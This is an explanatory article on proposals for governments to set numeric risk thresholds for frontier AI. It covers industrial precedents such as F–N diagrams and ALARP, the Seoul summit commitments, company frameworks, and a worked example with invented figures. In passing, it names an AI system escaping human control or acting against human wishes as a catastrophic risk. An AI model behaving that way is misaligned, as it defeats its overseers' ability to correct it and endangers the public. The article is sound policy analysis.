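# Proposals for Governments to Set Numeric Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI

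## What a numeric risk threshold is and how the question arose

A numeric risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. For example, a rule might allow a chemical plant at most a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of killing 50 people. Safety regulators in several industries have used such limits for decades. Since 2023, researchers and officials have debated whether governments should set one for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. They are concerned with large harms, such as terrorists building a pathogen with a model's help or a system escaping human control. For now, each developer largely decides for itself how much of this risk to accept, and laws that put numbers on an AI catastrophe mostly define how severe it must be, without limiting its probability.

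### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

In this debate, risk means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, which is the traditional definition in safety engineering. In 2009 the International Organization for Standardization adopted a looser definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which counts even the possibility of a large profit as a risk. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, uses the older definition because it dealt with deaths at sea. Most writers on AI catastrophe also use the older definition.

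A risk threshold limits risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that such limits should inform the choice of other thresholds, and gives a template: an AI system may add no more than Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do economic damage of size X. Whoever sets the threshold still has to choose X and Y. Because the template limits an increase, it concerns marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. A limit on marginal risk depends heavily on the point of comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each model is compared only with the previous one, ten releases in a row can each add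 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster without exceeding a limit of 0.1, but together add a full percentage point.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. Developers test their models against it to decide when to tighten security or hold back a release. The biology threshold in OpenAI's safety framework covers a model that spreads the ability to create a new biological threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, which "could cause millions of deaths", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of what companies have published.

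A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model receives extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 arithmetic operations. Compute thresholds are convenient because developers can calculate the figure before training starts, but they are a crude guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that better algorithms may allow high-risk systems to be built with less computation than once thought necessary, and that some large models have only benign abilities. It recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter at most.

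### Individual risk, societal risk and the F–N diagram

Older industries have had to decide whose risk a limit should cover. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a given exposed person, while societal risk is the yearly chance of a single event that kills many people. Activities with the same individual risk can have very different societal risks. Suppose an activity exposes a million people, each of whom has a one in a million chance per year of dying from it. That could mean about one death a year, or a one in a million chance per year that everybody dies at once. Individual risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk alone would allow both or neither.

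Engineers display the difference on an F–N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Both axes are usually logarithmic. The curve for a plant or a shipping route can only fall or stay level from left to right, because every accident that kills at least a hundred people also kills at least ten. A regulator then draws a limit line across the diagram, and a curve that rises above the line anywhere has failed. The line normally has the form

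F = C / N^a

where C fixes its height and a its steepness. With a = 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With a = 2 it must be a hundred times as rare, which builds in a special aversion to catastrophe. Spouge and Skjong found both slopes in use, and no consistency between industries in the height of the line or the range of deaths it covers.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. This gives a single point through which such a line can run. With a = 1, the limit for an accident killing 1,000 people is one in 100,000 per year; with a = 2, it is one in two million. For an event killing a million people, the limits are one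 in 100 million and one in two trillion. For the death tolls that worry people about AI, the choice of slope can therefore matter far more than the starting figure. HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

HSE's figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, not from a theory of acceptable risk. Parliament discussed the risks from these installations, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. The figure's effect depends on what counts as one activity. HSE treats all the chemical units that a company controls within one site boundary as one activity, and does the same for a whole cross-country pipeline. A limit for AI would need a similar decision, since a ceiling for each model permits a higher total risk than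 the same ceiling for each company or for the industry.

### The three bands

Regulators seldom divide risks simply into safe and unsafe. HSE first set out its "tolerability of risk" approach for nuclear power stations, and the approach later spread to other major hazards in the UK. It has three bands, with the following boundaries for individual risk.

| Band | Yearly chance of death | What follows |
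|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity stops or changes, whatever its benefits, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the upper limit and 1 in a million | The operator must keep reducing the risk until further cuts are not reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more |

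ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires an operator to keep reducing risk, even below the upper limit, until the cost of further cuts would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. In 2001, HSE's benchmark for the benefit of preventing one death was about £1 million. An operator could not reject a measure expected to save one life because it cost slightly more than that, since the test is deliberately weighted towards safety. A government that adopted a ceiling for AI without the ALARP duty would be adopting only part of the British system, and a developer just under the ceiling would have no reason to reduce risk further.

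HSE also treats its numbers as guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense", not as a mechanical test. It says the upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often determines whether a risk is acceptable before the limits do. Spouge and Skjong similarly recommend using F–N lines to find where risk could be reduced, not to prove that an activity is unacceptable. HSE has kept the bands, and in 2025, while reviewing its guidance to inspectors, it said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

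### From NIST to Seoul

Early official guidance on AI used the vocabulary of risk management but set no numeric limits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework defines risk by probability and consequence in its opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations were to follow existing rules and, where none existed, "should define reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves. NIST also advised that development and deployment should cease safely where "catastrophic risks are present", but gave no probability at which a catastrophic risk counts as present. Frontier AI had almost no established limits, so this left developers to decide how much risk was acceptable.

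The British government went further that October, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed practices companies could adopt, including specifying in advance "risk thresholds" that limit the risk they would accept. Officials wanted each threshold tied to observations concrete enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. They also suggested lower buffer thresholds, so that a company would act before a model reached the dangerous level. Because thresholds often concern harms that a company imposes on the rest of society, the officials said companies might set them in consultation with outsiders, "including relevant government authorities".

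The British text was weaker than the phrase "risk threshold" suggests. It linked the thresholds to dangerous capabilities and allowed the criteria for accepting risk to be "quantitative or qualitative", such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so a company could follow it without stating a probability. The government also told readers not to treat the document as policy "that must be enacted".

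At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the voluntary pledges in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it had chosen them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

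The pledge was carefully worded on the role of governments. Companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters. The pledge gives it no veto and no duty to reply, and gives no named role to the governments of other countries where a catastrophe might happen. The UK Government used stronger wording in a press release, announcing that developers "will take input from governments and AI Safety Institutes". These institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI and advise ministers, usually without power to regulate.

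The next day, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, 27 countries and the European Union acknowledged that they had a role, in partnership with the private sector, civil society, academia and others, in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They planned to work on these thresholds and aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the French summit. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds.

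At Seoul, the companies undertook to decide when a risk is "intolerable", meaning that it may not be taken. Governments undertook to help identify when a risk becomes "severe", a word that describes the risk without deciding whether it may be taken. China did not join the ministerial statement, although one of its companies had signed the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' pledge in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

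### What the companies published

The Seoul commitments allowed a company to define its thresholds by "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or other relevant factors, as long as someone could assess whether a model had crossed them. Most companies chose capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, counts twelve published policies and lists capability thresholds first among the features they share. The Frontier Model Forum defends the choice as a compromise. It argues that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but that developers can test capabilities today and lack the historical data and well-understood failure modes that let aviation regulators estimate the probability of a disaster.

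The drawback of the compromise is that knowing what a model can do does not determine how likely harm is. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect outside conditions, such as how many people are trying to cause it. An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Let p be the chance that one group, using the model, succeeds in a mass-casualty attack, and let n be the number of groups that try each year. If the attempts are independent, the yearly chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, the yearly risk is one in 10,000 with one group trying and about one in 100 with a hundred groups trying, even though the model, its test scores and its position relative to the capability threshold are the same in both cases.

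OpenAI defines the kind of severity a risk threshold needs. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the company only partial credit because OpenAI does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to this definition or specify how many thousands it means. Under the review's criteria, companies should state the maximum risk they will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity, and keep that statement separate from the indicators they use to test for the risk. Outsiders can learn from OpenAI's definition roughly how large a disaster the company is trying to prevent, but not whether it would release a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing one.

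## The case for a legal ceiling set by the state

Supporters of a legal ceiling think no company should decide for itself whether to release a model with a one in a thousand chance of killing thousands of people. They want the state to set a maximum probability for such outcomes and bar developers from proceeding until they show that their systems' risk falls below it. *Taking control* (2023), an early version of the idea, proposes prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer supplies evidence of safety. It cites nuclear safety, where regulators commonly set a concrete risk level that operators may not exceed. *Affirmative safety* (2024) similarly argues that regulators could demand evidence that developers keep certain risks below acceptable levels, and that a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough.

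The burden of proof may matter more than the number. Suppose the legal maximum is one in 1,000 per year, and credible estimates of a new model's risk range from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The developer could release the model if the regulator had to prove that the risk was above the limit, but not if the developer had to prove that it was below.

### Who bears the risk and who gains

The argument starts from consent. People can refuse a medicine or stay off an aeroplane, but they cannot opt out of a pandemic that terrorists started with a model's help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of state-set limits. In a February 2026 interview, Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette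 with every human being on earth". Some people inside the industry agree. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit, warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

The argument from consent supports giving the decision to a body that answers both to the people exposed to the risk and to those who would benefit from AI. An elected government does so, at least in principle, while a company answers mainly to its owners. The argument does not determine how low the limit should be, because people who never agreed to the risk have not agreed to give up the benefits either. Someone waiting for a drug that AI might help discover could object to a strict ceiling.

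An AI company's shareholders gain if it releases a model, and can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to gain $50 billion by releasing a model, and society as a whole, including the company, expects to gain $500 billion. A catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion but the shareholders at most $1 trillion. On expected value alone, release is worthwhile for the shareholders if the chance of catastrophe is below roughly 5%, but for society only if it is below about 0.5%. Even a company that estimated the risk honestly would therefore accept up to ten times as much risk as is worthwhile for society.

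This reasoning fits a large but limited disaster better than extinction, which would kill the shareholders too. For extinction, Russell points to competition. He says the chief executive of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because investors would fire them. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, adds that competitors would quickly take their place. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says people in the companies admit they are not really working on how to control such systems, because they need to release the next version before their competitors do.

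Much of this is Russell's account of private conversations, and a chief executive may have reasons to sound reluctant. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he could name only one, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said publicly that he wished to stop. There is better public evidence of the pressure to continue. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, state that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, not to set a numeric ceiling, but the pressure they describe helps the case for one. A company that stops alone loses its market and barely reduces the total risk, since its rivals carry on. A limit that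 binds all of them would let each company be cautious without losing its position.

A company can also set its limit after it has paid to train a model and seen the test results. By then it knows which limits the model would pass, and its staff can talk themselves into one of those without anybody lying. There is some evidence that companies weaken their limits under pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". They are not neutral, since the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and Russell sat on the panel. The companies may also have had good reasons for the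 changes, such as a better understanding of what their tests measure. A legislature can weaken its limits too, but it has to do so in public and usually without a particular finished model in mind.

### Russell's demand for a limit on each kind of harm

Russell's proposals have become more numerical over time. Fortune (2023) described his plan as a series of red lines that governments worldwide would set. A red line rules out a capability or behaviour regardless of safeguards, so it needs no probability. By December 2025 he was asking companies, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), to prove that they could cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, a figure he took from nuclear reactors. He complained that companies admitted to far higher risks and could "neither justify nor improve those numbers". Two months later he told NDTV that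 governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

The law could set a separate limit on the likelihood of each consequence, requiring deadlier events to be rarer, as the limit line on an F–N diagram does. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives regulators the same advice. It borrows a grid from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The grid plots five levels of likelihood against five of severity and marks the unacceptable combinations. Developers would submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators would also review a "risk case", an argument that the system is not safe enough.

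### How four other industries divide the work

Other dangerous industries rarely choose their own limits. The fullest comparison with AI is *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They start from the premise that advanced AI could do irreversible, large-scale harm that is hard to predict and could cross borders. They compare it with four sectors that can harm the public and already have well-developed systems for assessing risk. They acknowledge that no other sector shares all of AI's key features, and that cross-border harm is a concern especially for nuclear power and aviation.

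In all four sectors, state agencies define what counts as safe enough, and operators have to prove that they comply. Every company of the same type in a country faces the same rules, and oversight continues after approval.

| Sector | What the operator has to show | Continuing oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | That the plant meets the regulator's safety requirements, in order to get a licence | Inspections, updated safety analyses |
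| Food | That products meet limits on, for example, pesticide residues | Regular inspections and audits |
| Medicines | Through trials, that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks | Monitoring of side effects after release |
| Aviation | That designs and operations are safe, in order to get a licence | Audits and safety reporting during daily operations |

The study supports state authority more firmly than it supports a numeric ceiling. Britain's nuclear regulator judges each plant individually and relies mainly on the ALARP duty, with numbers playing a smaller role. Denmark and Japan weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits to patients, so they can accept much more danger from a drug for a deadly disease than from a headache pill. The choice of sectors also biases the result toward state authority, because sectors with mature regulation tend to have regulators in charge.

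Behrens and Özcan illustrate the alternative with US banking before 2008, when regulators largely trusted banks to assess and manage their own risks. The banks took on more and more risk, which contributed to the housing bubble and the global financial crisis. The crisis had many causes, but it is a fair example of companies choosing a level of risk that suited them and not the public.

Governments have also tended to act late. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam's collapse in 1976. Medicines regulation took shape after scandals such as the one over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Frontier AI is typical of young industries in this respect, and supporters of a ceiling take that as a reason not to wait for its first disaster. Russell told NDTV that one chief executive regarded a Chernobyl-scale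 disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

Behrens and Özcan reviewed AI companies' policies in October 2024 and found an "inversion" of the usual arrangement, in which the companies defined acceptable risk and how to measure it, and state institutes could test a model only with its developer's permission. The rules also differed between companies. If a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic's policy required a halt to development, while OpenAI's appeared to allow development to continue as long as the model was not released. Policies have since become more complete as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

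### Asking companies to state their numbers

A ceiling is useless without an estimate to compare with it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies should already be producing such estimates. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, in a series that does not represent the views of the whole institute. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. None of the frameworks specified how much residual risk (the risk left after all safeguards) the company would accept, or described a process for assigning probabilities to anything.

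Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk it expects to create, the reliability of its safeguards, and how often its tests may miss a danger. Each company should also explain how it reached its figures and say how much residual risk it would accept. Rough guesses would do. If a company reported a 5% chance of catastrophe through routes it has not anticipated, readers would at least know that it did not mean 0.2%. Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a well-supported claim that the risk is below a stated percentage could justify the omission, but a lack of understanding could not.

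They suspect that the silence is at least partly deliberate, because they expect an honest estimate would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether the companies should exist. They also point out that Anthropic removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. They admit that they can only guess how much of the problem is motivated reasoning and how much is honest error. They think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, but the gaps they found in the documents do not depend on that belief.

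They address their demand to companies, which would still choose how much risk to accept. Adding a state ceiling makes the incentive problem worse in one respect. A high estimate now embarrasses a developer, but under a ceiling the developer would lose permission to proceed. Collman and colleagues would accept estimates given in closed sessions to auditors and regulators, provided the auditors and regulators had the skill to recognise inadequate estimates and the power to halt the research. That requires a government with considerable expertise.

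### Legitimacy and competence

The arguments from consent and conflict of interest are reasons for companies not to choose the limit, but they do not show that governments would choose it well. Supporters can reply that choosing a limit and measuring risk are separate jobs. Behrens and Özcan describe the acceptable level as largely a "judgment call" about trade-offs, since only a complete ban would bring the risk to zero, and a ban would also remove the benefits. An engineer may know far more than a minister about how a model works, but this gives the engineer no special right to decide how many lives the public should risk on it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work in this way, with the state deciding how severe various harms are and how much risk to accept, and developers having to demonstrate safety.

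The reply is partly right, but the two jobs overlap. A legislature that does not know what level of safety developers can reach may accidentally set a limit so strict that it bans every model, or so loose that it stops none. It also needs officials who can recognise a bad safety case, and the same 2025 recommendations include building that capacity in government. Experience alone may not be enough. American aviation regulators had decades of practice and numeric limits when two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. Boeing had not given the regulators critical information about an automated flight control feature.

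Politicians can endorse state control without choosing a number. The US congressman Ro Khanna (2026) responded to a resignation at Anthropic by calling for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, but he named no acceptable probability. His proposal would require certification before release and impose criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Mistral, a French developer, shares the worry about legitimacy but told Axios that the remedy is open models that outsiders can examine. It described "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" as itself a risk.

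Governments also have their own interest in proceeding. At the summit where Russell asked for limits, India's IT minister said the country expected more than $200 billion in AI investment over two years. The conflict would be greater if a government built frontier AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a single project to build human-level AI, would have the project's own board set its risk thresholds. The paper sensibly suggests a lower tolerance for an irreversible loss of control than for some other harms. But a board that also wanted the project to succeed would face much the same temptation as a company's directors, so the case for an outside limit would apply to it too.

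### When one state decides for others

The consent argument also counts against a government that acts alone. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if it alone set the limit for American developers, the other 96% would face the danger without a vote on it.

Nuclear regulators have never fully solved this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency issues safety standards, many of which are not legally binding, and leaves specific risk thresholds to national authorities. France's limit on the frequency of reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. Aviation rules have to be more compatible because aircraft land in other countries. A government can keep a foreign AI model off its market, just as it can refuse entry to an aircraft, but a market ban offers little protection against a system that escapes control abroad or a pathogen that someone abroad built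 with the model's help.

Suppose one country limits its developers to a one in a million yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe, and another allows one in 1,000. If the two risks are independent, people in both countries face a yearly risk of about one in 1,000. If both countries allowed one in 1,000, the risk would be about two in 1,000. The stricter ceiling therefore halves the risk, but that country's citizens still face about a thousand times the risk their own law permits. The reduction is smaller if developers move to the laxer country.

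Limits would probably differ if each country set its own. Bove describes China and the EU as taking a harder line on AI, while India has largely favored deregulation and the Trump administration has sought to scrap most state-level rules. Behrens and Özcan therefore want countries to agree first on which severe risks to address, and ideally to set acceptable levels of those risks internationally, in dialogue with groups that represent the people affected. Until then, a national ceiling could still cover much of the industry. At least five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index are American or have an American parent, so a US law could cover them, though not Alibaba or DeepSeek.

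## The case for using a state-set number to choose capability limits

A legal ceiling requires a new probability estimate for every model, and that estimate decides whether the developer may go ahead. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, would instead use the state-set number mainly to choose capability thresholds. Developers would keep testing their models against those thresholds, as they do now. Someone would still have to estimate a probability, but only once for each capability threshold, and before a decision about a finished model depends on it.

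### Direct and indirect use

In what Koessler and colleagues call "direct use" of a risk threshold, a company estimates the risk of a decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, and compares the estimate with a limit fixed in advance. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. Most industries that have risk thresholds use them this way. A company that crosses the limit could be barred from going ahead, or it could only be required to notify its board or its regulator, who might have a veto, or to run further in-depth tests with outside evaluators.

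In indirect use, the limit shapes the rules that companies follow, and nobody has to compare each new model's risk with it. American nuclear regulators similarly consult their safety goals before imposing new requirements on power plants. For frontier AI, the rules would be capability thresholds with safeguards attached, chosen so that following them keeps the estimated risk below the limit.

The indirect method starts with the risk limit. The analyst then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from a system's abilities to a harm and gives each step a probability where possible. A complete model would contain every route to disaster, which isn't feasible for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. The analyst uses near misses, small-scale harms and past trends to estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed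 the limit, then checks how much the estimate changes under different assumptions. That level becomes the capability threshold. Finally, the analyst links the threshold to safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

Companies were already building risk models in 2024, but mostly without probabilities. Koessler and colleagues warn that leaving them out can make capability thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

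### A worked example with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. A government decides that no AI system may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The risk model contains a single scenario, in which five groups attempt such an attack each year. Without the system, each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With the system, and no safeguards, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. When chances are this small, the yearly risk is very nearly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds:

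Without the system: 5 × 1/100,000 = 0.5 in 10,000

With the system: 5 × 1/10,000 = 5 in 10,000

Added risk: 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 in 10,000

The system's added risk is more than four times the limit. Safeguards that remove four-fifths of it, for example by refusing dangerous requests and blocking suspicious users, would cut it to 0.9 in 10,000, and the developer could release the system.

The analyst finds the capability threshold by doing the same calculation in reverse. With five attempts a year, the limit allows each attempt's chance of success to rise by 2 in 100,000. A system therefore needs safeguards once it raises that chance from 1 in 100,000 to more than 3 in 100,000. Safeguards that remove four-fifths of the increase are enough if the system without them would raise the chance to no more than 11 in 100,000. Above that level, the developer needs stronger safeguards. The system in the example,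 at 10 in 100,000, is just below it.

Doubling one input at a time shows how fragile the verdict is.

| Input doubled | Added risk without safeguards | Added risk with safeguards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Attempts per year, from 5 to 10 | 9 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Chance of success with the system, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 9.5 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 | Fails |
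| Share of the increase that safeguards miss, from one-fifth to two-fifths | 4.5 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Chance of success without the system, from 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | Passes |

It is hard to believe that anyone could know the number of would-be mass murderers to within a factor of two, so a pass at 0.9 is weak evidence that the system is within the limit. The conclusion that the system needs safeguards is much more secure, because halving either the number of attempts or the chance of success with the system would still leave the risk without safeguards at least twice the limit. A rough risk model can show that a capability needs safeguards well before it can show that a particular set of safeguards is enough.

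The sum also treats its inputs as separate, but a tool that makes attacks easier may lead more people to attempt them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable, such as the quality of AI-written attack code, has a probability for each state it could be in, and new evidence about one variable changes the probabilities throughout the network. Where data are scarce, experts supply the starting figures. The analyst treats each expert's estimate as if it came from a sample of data, and uses a larger sample when the expert is more confident. In the invented example, an arrow could run from the system's usefulness to the number of attempts. If the system caused attempts to rise from five to ten, the added risk without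 safeguards would be 9.5 in 10,000.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing (fraud by deceptive messages), which is common enough to leave plenty of evidence. They do not propose a threshold, and they say the use of these networks in AI risk management is still underexplored. A network makes assumptions easier to inspect and update, but it would not show how many groups are planning a massacre.

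### What counts towards the limit

Koessler and colleagues want regulators or companies to decide which harms a limit covers before anyone picks a number. A limit on one scenario should be stricter than a limit on many, because it covers a smaller share of the total danger. American regulators used to limit each of three hazards from rocket launches (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about equally strict. If the invented limit of 1 in 10,000 covered every way a system could help to kill 1,000 people, the single scenario in the example would use up nine-tenths of it.

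A combined limit requires adding up different risks. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether traditional methods of combining risks work for frontier AI, whose harms range from cyberattacks to discrimination. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable when its other risks are low.

The period over which risk is counted also matters. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think that twelve months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but a terrorist group may need several years to develop a biological weapon. A rule that counted only harm within a year of a model's release would miss an attack that the group began with the model's help but carried out after that year.

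The American nuclear rules consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. AI companies sell their services worldwide, and a cyberattack can reach almost any connected machine, so a limit for AI may need to cover the whole world. A national government that accepted this would have to count deaths abroad toward the limit it sets for its own developers.

It is harder to decide which harms a model has caused. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" a given act. For a general-purpose model, that test would include a vast number of harms to which the model contributed only slightly. Koessler and colleagues suggest that one option is to count only direct effects. This would include injuries to users and attacks by criminals but exclude the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI. They admit that the line between direct and indirect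 effects can be unclear.

Koessler and colleagues prefer a limit on marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the invented example, the system makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, but the limit applies to the added 4.5 in 10,000. A new danger, such as a system acting on its own against human wishes, has no earlier level of risk to subtract. For the older dangers, the baseline might include models that competitors are expected to release soon. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

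### Five arguments for a risk threshold and four against

The main argument for a risk threshold is that it limits harm itself, while compute and capability thresholds limit only proxies for harm. A risk threshold can also express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. If a company found that its biology safeguards left ten times as many expected deaths as its cyber safeguards, it could move money from cyber to biology. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would make this possible, even without a threshold.

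They argue that a company can commission a risk estimate and then ignore it, whereas a capability limit ties the estimate to a decision. They add that setting the limit in advance guards against the motivated reasoning that supporters of a legal ceiling fear.

The remaining argument is that a regulation requiring particular safeguards may soon be obsolete, whereas a limit on risk lets companies choose their own safeguards and rewards those that find cheaper or better ones. However, the regulator then has to examine each company's risk estimates case by case, and may need to produce its own.

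Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of estimating risk the main weakness of their proposal. They share the Frontier Model Forum's worries about missing data and poorly understood failures. They add that the necessary knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. In the invented example, a developer might be able to estimate how much its system helps an attacker, but would probably need a government to tell it that there are five attempts a year.

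A common objection is that AI models are like electricity, which has countless uses that no supplier can foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem when they decide which consequences of an act someone is liable for. A regulator can likewise specify which effects count. They think a limit on frontier developers is most justified where a single event could do large-scale harm and no downstream company, such as one that builds a product on the model, could be held accountable instead.

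As with a legal ceiling, companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide a biological attack into stages, from idea to release, and ask different outside assessors to estimate the chance of success at each. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it hard to steer the total towards a convenient answer. However, this does not remove a bias the assessors share. If each of five assessors puts the chance of success at their stage a third too low, the estimate for the whole attack would be 87% too low.

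The last objection Koessler and colleagues address is that whoever sets the limit must make moral judgments about how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Individuals find these questions difficult, and societies are even less likely to agree on them. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model, so the difficulty is a reason to start the public discussion early.

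### Inform, not determine

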